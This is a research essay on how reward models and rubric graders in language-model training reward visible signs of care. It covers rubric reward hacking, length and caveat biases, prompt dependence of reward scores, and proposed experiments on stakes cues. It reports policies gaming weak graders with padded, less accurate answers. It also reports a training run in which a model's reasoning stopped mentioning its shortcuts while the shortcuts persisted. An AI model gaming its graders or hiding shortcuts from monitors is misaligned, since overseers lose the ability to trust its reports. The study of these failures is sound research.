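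In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on medical and science questions. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results. The strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

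The weak grader was easy to exploit. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of its newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion weights, showed a similar rise in medicine. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

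Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a passage because it was on the right topic. An answer that mentions every topic can therefore earn credit for points it doesn't fully make.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The panel's average scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

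| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

One reason may be that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style. Only 8.6% went to criteria that rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. Writing down what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

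| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
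| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

A rough calculation illustrates the incentive. The rubrics averaged 26 criteria, so a typical criterion carried about 4% of the weight. Suppose that adding a sentence has a 50% chance of meeting such a criterion, and a 30% chance of introducing an error that forfeits the 3.6% for having no false statements. The expected change in reward, in percentage points, is

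0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 3.6 = 0.92

The sentence is worth adding even though it is wrong nearly a third of the time. The first error loses the 3.6%, so each sentence after that gains two points on average with nothing more to lose. This holds even if the grader notices every error.

Scores on disclaimer criteria improved more than scores on any other type, but the judges without the rubric rated the answers no safer than before. A generic line about consulting a doctor meets the criterion whether or not it helps the reader. Human raters gave such phrases almost no credit, and reward models penalised plain expressions of doubt, so rubric graders are so far the most likely source of extra caveats in a model's answers.

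Rubrics could also make the reward for caveats depend on the prompt, because each prompt has its own criteria. If the people or models that write rubrics ask for disclaimers mainly when a question sounds serious, training would reward disclaimers mainly on serious-sounding questions. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't examine this. They did not compare the same question with and without a stakes cue, and their medical questions may all have been serious enough to call for warnings.

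### How far to trust the rubric result

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about rubric design as correlational. Answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 as they met more of the presence criteria, but no experiment changed the balance of the criteria to test whether answers would then stay short and accurate. They suggest reweighting the criteria or adding targeted penalties as a next step. They also trained only one model per configuration, so some of the differences between configurations may be due to chance.

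Another reason for caution is that the judges without the rubric were told to score conciseness before giving an overall verdict, and to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter and fully accurate one. The trained model's answers differed from the starting model's in much the same way. Judges without this instruction, or patients who wanted a thorough answer, might have preferred the starting model less often.

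The factual scores also need careful reading because the scale counted errors instead of measuring their rate. An answer with one or two minor errors earned a 5, and one with three or four errors earned a 3. If an answer triples in length and its claims stay equally reliable, its score falls. Separate counts of claims fit this explanation. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01). A reader of the longer answer would find more mistakes, but also more correct information.

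The decline was smaller on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Overall quality, judged without the rubric, fell by 0.24 points, and factual correctness by 0.42. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller decline to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria. But that can't explain the smaller fall in scores from judges who never saw a rubric, since the policy had trained on the original rubrics in both cases. A simpler explanation is that answers grew by 67% on HealthBench, compared with 177% in the other case.

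Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The evidence isn't fully independent, because both papers come largely from the company Scale AI and take their training rubrics from the same collection. The researchers trained the model on medical rubrics and regularly tested it during training on the hardest HealthBench questions. Scores from the grader used in training, GPT-4o-mini, climbed to 72%. Scores from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600. A difference in strictness alone wouldn't explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose.

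In the same paper, Yang and colleagues point out that many criteria, such as "well-organized", are templates that recur across prompts. A policy could satisfy that criterion everywhere by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary. To weaken the incentive for such habits, they removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 16.4 points when about half of the criteria were removed, compared with 21.5 points when none were.

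Recurring criteria of this kind would encourage visible diligence on every prompt, whether or not it mentions a career or a tip.

### Correcting one sign of care at a time

If graders reward a sign of care too much, removing that reward may not solve the problem, because signs of care tend to occur together or replace one another. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias shifts a policy towards another. In their main example, a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers by about a sixth but left the model more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

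The penalty also made the model's confidence less informative, which didn't happen in models trained without it. The AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.72 without the penalty and 0.65 with the strongest one. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the problem.

The simple model of answer length helps explain how this can happen. Suppose that length and expressed confidence both follow bell curves among the starting model's answers, and that a developer subtracts λ points of reward per word. Compared with training without the penalty, the two averages change by

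change in length = −λ · Var(length) / β

change in confidence = −λ · Cov(length, confidence) / β

Expressions of doubt add words, so longer answers may tend to be less confident. The covariance between length and confidence is then negative, so a penalty on length raises confidence. If their correlation is −0.3 and the penalty shortens answers by one standard deviation, confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. This happens because the penalty shifts the policy towards shorter answers, which tend to be more confident. The size of this effect is the same whether or not the reward model rewards confidence.

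These correlations are only a rough guide to what a correction will do. In 14,375 answers to people who had asked whether they were in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In their training experiment, a length penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave way to a user, although the correlation suggests it might make the model more sycophantic as well. Giving way to a user is a somewhat different kind of sycophancy from siding with someone who asks whether they were wrong, and the correlation may also have been different in the small Llama model.

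The researchers prove that testing the corrected reward model alone on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far. This holds for any score calculated from those answers, even if the developer knows the true quality of each one. In the proof, four cases differ only in the starting model. They share the same reward model, correction and test answers, so every possible test score is the same in all four. The trained policies still turn out differently, because each depends on the answers its starting model tends to write.

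To test a corrected reward model, researchers need to train a policy with it, or at least use it to select among a policy's answers, and then measure both the quality of the results and the features the correction was supposed to leave unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success by this standard. For twelve of the methods, results improved after training or selection, but the papers did not report how the other features had changed.

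For visible diligence, this means a fall in the targeted feature is weak evidence of success. A developer who stopped rewarding disclaimers would also have to check whether answers had become longer, more confident or more likely to claim a check that never happened. Correcting several features at once helps only with the features that someone thought to measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes a more general approach, introducing a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

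### Training on written reasoning

Training can also make a policy less open about what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. It looked at shortcuts (reward hacking) and how often the reasoning mentioned them.

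During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Together these figures suggest that the model mostly changed its wording. Suppose that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while those that the reasoning mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So openly acknowledged shortcuts would have fallen by about 10% while the telltale terms fell by 61%, and most of the remaining drop in those terms would have come from the model using fewer of them per shortcut. Someone who tracked only those terms would have thought that shortcuts were becoming less common.

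Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the thoughts. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run, so direct pressure on the written reasoning probably caused the change in the first. Developers of reasoning models can choose whether graders see the chain of thought. If graders see it, training can shape it to look careful, as it can with the final answer. Hiding it removes this direct pressure, though some indirect influence may remain.

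## Whether preference training ties visible diligence to stakes

Preference training makes signs of care more common when the reward model rewards them. To tie those signs to stakes, the reward model has to score diligent-looking answers further above other answers when the prompt mentions stakes. Its scores must therefore depend on a part of the prompt that doesn't change the task.

Consider the opposite extreme, a reward model that gives each answer y a fixed score q(y) whatever the question, and then adds an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

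r(x, y) = q(y) + c(x)

The diligent-looking answer then scores q(diligent) − q(plain) higher than the plain one on every prompt, whether or not the prompt mentions stakes, so training with this reward model could not teach a policy to respond to stakes.

### How much scores depend on the prompt

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* tested this dependence with four reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. A language model wrote 8 or 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. The researchers repeated the selection with the question removed from the reward model's input, and again with the question replaced by one from a different problem. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected solutions over four sets of problems.

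| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, scoring whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, scoring each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Deleting the question barely reduced the benefit of selection for the Skywork models. It reduced the benefit by 29% and 23% for the two Llama models, which is more than the "minor" drop the paper describes. Using a wrong question removed the whole benefit for both Llama models and most of it for the larger Skywork model.

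The reward models could not have responded this way to a wrong question if they ignored the question. More likely, they can do without it because a written solution repeats the numbers and terms of its problem, which also lets them detect a mismatch. Consistent with this, changing the numbers in the question disturbed the scores more than deleting the question did. However, a solution rarely repeats what the user said about their career, so a reward model can't recover a stakes cue from the answer in the same way. These reward models also learned to predict correctness, not human preferences.

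*Poolwise* ran a broader test on six reward models that score general helpfulness, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model scored about 1,000 answers, pairing each answer with its own prompt and with four others chosen at random. The wrong prompts lowered the average score by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model. Answers scored higher with their own prompt than with any of the four wrong ones in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

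Smaller changes to the request also affected scores. Prompts about a related task lowered scores by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations, and a broader question that included the original one lowered them by 0.67 to 1.19. Rewording the original prompt changed scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 on average, in either direction.

The scores from these six models must depend on how well the answer fits the prompt. If they followed the formula r(x, y) = q(y) + c(x), c(x) would average out over many random swaps and leave no penalty, because each prompt serves as the wrong one about as often as the right one.

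A stakes-dependent preference requires that dependence, but the dependence alone is not enough to produce one. Under a prompt about tax, a plain answer about baking bread and a diligent-looking one would both lose points, perhaps by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged. A stakes cue also adds no new request, so it is more like a rewording of the prompt than a different task, and rewordings had the smallest effect.

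Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that reward models still rely too heavily on features unrelated to the prompt, such as length and an agreeable tone. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone, reasoning that an answer that addresses a request should contain information about it. They used the decoder's error as an extra signal to train a reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, which suggests that ordinary training leaves some information in the prompt unused.

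However, their theory assumes that stylistic features are independent of the prompt, so it cannot account for a caveat that deserves more credit on one prompt than on another.

### Preferences that vary with the request

Human raters in the PRISM conversations rewarded length more on controversial topics than in unguided conversations. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model around such differences. They argue that length is part of what people want from some requests, such as "Explain to me like I'm five", and a distraction in others, such as a question about what makes garlic spicy. Corrections that remove the reward for length everywhere therefore also remove a real preference that people have for some requests.

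Their reward model combines three outputs:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length(x, y)

Training pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with length and the length score to correlate closely with length. The weight w(x) depends only on the prompt and determines how much length counts. A preference for length that depends on stakes has the same form, with a larger w(x) when the prompt contains a stakes cue.

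Bu and colleagues trained this model on human choices between answers to questions. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with two that correct for length in the same way on every prompt.

| Reward model | Agreement with human choices | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Training data balanced for length | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
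| Separate length score, discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weight depends on the prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The uniform corrections reduced agreement with people by three to four points, while the adaptive version raised it by one. The paper labels the queries in the last two columns "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral", but it sorted them by which answer people chose. A rater who chose at random could put the same query in either group, so the split doesn't show that the queries themselves needed answers of different lengths.

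In a more relevant test, Bu and colleagues took forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and found that the correlation between human ratings and length differed from one forum to another. The adaptive model's reliance on length followed these differences more closely than that of the ordinary model or the one with a discarded length score. A reward model can therefore learn from ordinary comparisons to value length more for some kinds of question. The stakes are usually higher in legal advice than in baking, but the two also differ in what a complete answer contains, so this result doesn't show that the preference depends on stakes.

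They also trained policies against all four reward models. Average answer length rose from 198 before training to 261 with the ordinary reward model and 228 with the adaptive one. Because these averages cover all prompts, they don't show whether the policy trained with the adaptive model learned to write at length only where people wanted it or just wrote a little less everywhere.

### The missing direct tests

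Two measurements would directly test whether preference training ties visible diligence to stakes. The first would compare a reward model's scores for the same pair of answers with and without a stakes cue in the prompt. The second would compare how one model responds to incentive prompts before and after preference training. No published example of either has been found.

*Context Over Content* (2026) comes closest to the first. Language models judged fixed pieces of content, and in some conditions their instructions included an added sentence about the consequences of the scores. Low scores would lead to the judged model being retrained in one condition and permanently shut down in another. In a third, high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The researchers predicted that the judges would become more lenient in the first two conditions and stricter in the third, but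 in the third they became more lenient.

One sentence about consequences can therefore change an automated judge's verdict on unchanged text. But the stakes in this experiment are for the model being judged, not the user, and the sentence is addressed to the judge rather than included in a request. If the sentence made the judge equally lenient towards every answer, it also would not change which answer won a comparison. The experiment would be relevant to visible diligence if it showed that the added sentence helped careful-looking text more than plain text.

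### Scoring fixed pairs under paired prompts

The first missing test requires no training, which makes it the cheapest. For each of several hundred tasks, researchers would prepare a plain answer and a diligent-looking one with the same substance, for example with the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. A reward model would score both answers under the neutral prompt x₀ and the incentive prompt x₁. The quantity of interest is the change in the diligent-looking answer's lead:

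T = [r(x₁, diligent) − r(x₁, plain)] − [r(x₀, diligent) − r(x₀, plain)]

If T is positive, the reward model favors the diligent-looking answer more strongly after the stakes cue, and ideal training would multiply the odds of that answer by an extra exp(T/β) when the cue is present. With β at 0.1, a T of 0.05 would raise those odds by an extra 65%.

The number of pairs needed is manageable. In the simple model of answer length, the stakes-dependent reward corresponds to a T of 0.1 for an answer with 100 extra words. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a cue randomly shifts each score by about as much as the rewordings in *Poolwise* did. About 400 pairs would then give an 80% chance of detecting that T, whereas a test using human choices would need about 6,400 comparisons for each kind of prompt.

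Several control prompts would help to interpret the result:

- A harmless rewording, or an irrelevant sentence as long as the cue, shows how large T can be when nothing important changes.
- An open request for a detailed answer shows what T looks like when the user really wants more. If the cue favours the same features in the same proportions, the reward model probably treats it as an implied request for detail.
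- A cue followed by a request for a single number shows whether the extra reward for diligence survives when the user has no use for it.

The pairs should also test different signs of care separately, including headings, boilerplate caveats and false claims of having checked. Another pair should combine these signs, because small effects can add up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* analysed why judges preferred texts written after a passage about performing well, and found many small differences, all in the same direction, with none dominant. Its tables list only features that both increased after the passage and appealed to the judges. A study of displayed care should also report features that increased without appealing to anyone, since those would be evidence against the idea that graders' preferences produced them.

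If T stayed near zero across many reward models, the most direct mechanism for the view would lack support. The view could still be true if the policy had learned to treat the cue as a sign of hard questions, or if the preference came from other graders. Researchers can run the same test on human raters. With rubric graders, the cue may affect the criteria before any scoring, because whoever writes them sees the prompt. Researchers could have a model write one rubric for each version of the prompt and count the criteria that reward disclaimers.

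A clearly positive T would establish that the incentive exists in that reward model. Whether a policy picks it up is a separate matter.

### Comparing the gap across training stages

The second experiment would give the same prompts, some mentioning an incentive and some neutral, to successive versions of one model. Some developers publish these versions. For example, the open model Tulu 3 has separate releases for supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers would collect many answers per prompt from each version and measure their length, headings, caveats, claimed checks, and correctness.

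If preference training teaches models to look more thorough when stakes are mentioned, the difference in apparent thoroughness between answers to prompts with and without stakes should widen during that training, with little change in correctness. If the difference is already present after supervised fine-tuning and stays the same size, that would suggest imitation. If it first appears during training with verifiable rewards, it would be hard to attribute to graders' tastes, especially if correctness also rises.

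That last result would still not be enough, because unequal spread could produce a similar one. In the earlier example, unequal spread widened the gap from 10 words to 32, and a stakes-dependent reward widened it to 35. The two increases would look much the same in a comparison of training stages.

Measuring the spreads before training helps to tell them apart. Suppose that preference training lengthens the neutral answers by Δ₀ words. If the reward per word is the same with and without the cue, and lengths follow a bell curve, the answers to the incentive prompt should lengthen by Δ₀ · s₁²/s₀². The predicted gap is then

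predicted gap = (m₁ − m₀) + Δ₀ · (s₁²/s₀² − 1)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation before training, with 1 for the incentive prompt and 0 for the neutral one. With spreads of 60 and 50 words, the prediction is 10 + 50 × 0.44 = 32 words, so an observed gap of 32 needs no further explanation. With equal spreads the prediction is 10 words, and an observed gap of 35 would call for one.

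This correction works less well on real answers for two reasons. First, their lengths have a long tail, and strong training can depend on very long answers that rarely appear in a sample. Second, the reward per word changes with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a flexible curve of reward against length. The curve was steep for short answers and flat for long ones, and in some cases it fell slightly for the longest.

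A curve like this can shrink the gap even though the curve is the same for both prompts. Suppose the starting model writes 200 words after the neutral prompt and 300 after the incentive prompt, with a spread of 50 words for each, and that k/β is 0.02 around 200 words but 0.01 around 300. Training would then lengthen the answers to about 250 and 325 words, and the gap would fall from 100 words to 75. A comparison of stages would suggest that preference training had weakened the link to stakes, even though graders had paid no attention to stakes. The same flattening could also hide a real stakes-dependent preference.

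Researchers can compare odds ratios for features that an answer either has or lacks, such as a caveat, because a uniform reward leaves those ratios unchanged. This works only if the feature doesn't tend to occur with another rewarded feature. If long answers contain more caveats, an uneven reward for length will also change the odds ratio for caveats.

### Training matched policies

In the third experiment, researchers would train several copies of one starting model on the same prompts with the same settings, changing only the reward. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used a similar design. For each dimension of opinion or behaviour it studied, it compared six RLHF runs that used the same questions, prompts and data split and differed only in the reward model.

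Comparing a policy trained with the reward for visible diligence to one trained without it is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. If the reward per word is zero, training adds nothing to length, whatever the spread, so the gap stays at its starting size under either explanation. Researchers also need a policy trained with the same reward for diligence whether or not the cue is present.

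| Reward for visible diligence | Gap if a stakes-dependent preference caused the widening | Gap if unequal spread caused the widening |
|---|---|---|
| As the reward model learned it | Widens | Widens |
| Same average size, equal with and without the cue | Stays near its starting size | Widens about as much |
| Removed | Stays near its starting size | Stays near its starting size |
| Deliberately larger after the cue | Widens further | Widens further |

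The second row separates the two explanations. For length, one way to build this condition is to take the reward model of Bu and colleagues, compute w(x) for each task with and without the cue, and use the average for both. The last row checks whether the experiment can detect an effect. If the gap failed to widen even when the preference was deliberately planted, the training was too weak or the measurements too coarse, and a null result elsewhere in the table would mean little.

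If the gap still widened in the second row and the spreads were equal, the policy might have learned to treat the cue as a sign of a hard question. Researchers could test this by adding cues at random to easy and hard training tasks, so that cues are unrelated to difficulty.

The outcomes should include correctness and a measure of empty checking. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) has a suitable measure of empty checking. It uses the term "format shell" for a response that follows a template and looks like a verification but checks nothing of substance. Some of its prompts ask the model to act on a claim with a statistical flaw, which a real check could find. The study also keeps the scorer used in training separate from the final ratings. This matters here because a policy trained with one scorer tends to score well on it.

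### What can go wrong with matched training

Changing only one sign of care at a time is hard. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained copies of a model with 27 billion weights on the same 519 prompts and varied only the example answers each copy learned to imitate. The copies learned from written examples rather than rewards, but the same logic applies to the comparison. Han then asked each copy 8,139 questions about social situations that gave too little information for an answer, and recorded how often it gave one anyway. Before this training, the model did so 18.6% of the time. The table shows the change from that rate, in percentage points, for three training runs of each kind.

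| Example answers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with hedging | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| The same answers cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, rewritten in a plain style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Short, with hedging | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

Han shortened the answers to isolate the effect of length, but cutting off the end also lowered the share of examples with hedging from 51.5% to 23.5%, because answers tend to commit to a position at the start and qualify it later. The model trained on the shortened answers still typically wrote about 1,300 characters, roughly the same as after training on the full-length examples.

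Han then added the last group to separate length from hedging. This time the model did write short answers, but results varied so much across the three runs that the responsible feature remains unknown. If every group varied as much as this one, an experiment would need about 18 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two points. A test of stakes-dependent rewards would face the same problem, so it would need repeated runs and a check that each reward changed the feature it targeted and left the others roughly unchanged.

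Han's other main result suggests how to handle length when counting caveats. Training on short, plain answers reduced the share of expected risk warnings in the model's investment guidance by about 22 percentage points. When Han asked both the original and the trained model for answers of a set length, the difference shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters or more, and to about zero at 200 or fewer. Most of the missing warnings had evidently gone because the answers were shorter. (Han could not confirm from the stored records which version of the model had produced each set of these answers.)

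Han had first tried adjusting statistically for length but abandoned the approach because training changes both length and warnings, and adjusting for one effect of training distorts the estimate of the other. The same objection applies to stakes cues, which can change both length and caveats. Researchers could instead ask for 200 words in both the incentive prompt and the neutral prompt. If the incentive prompt still produced more caveats or more claims of having checked, longer answers would not explain the difference.
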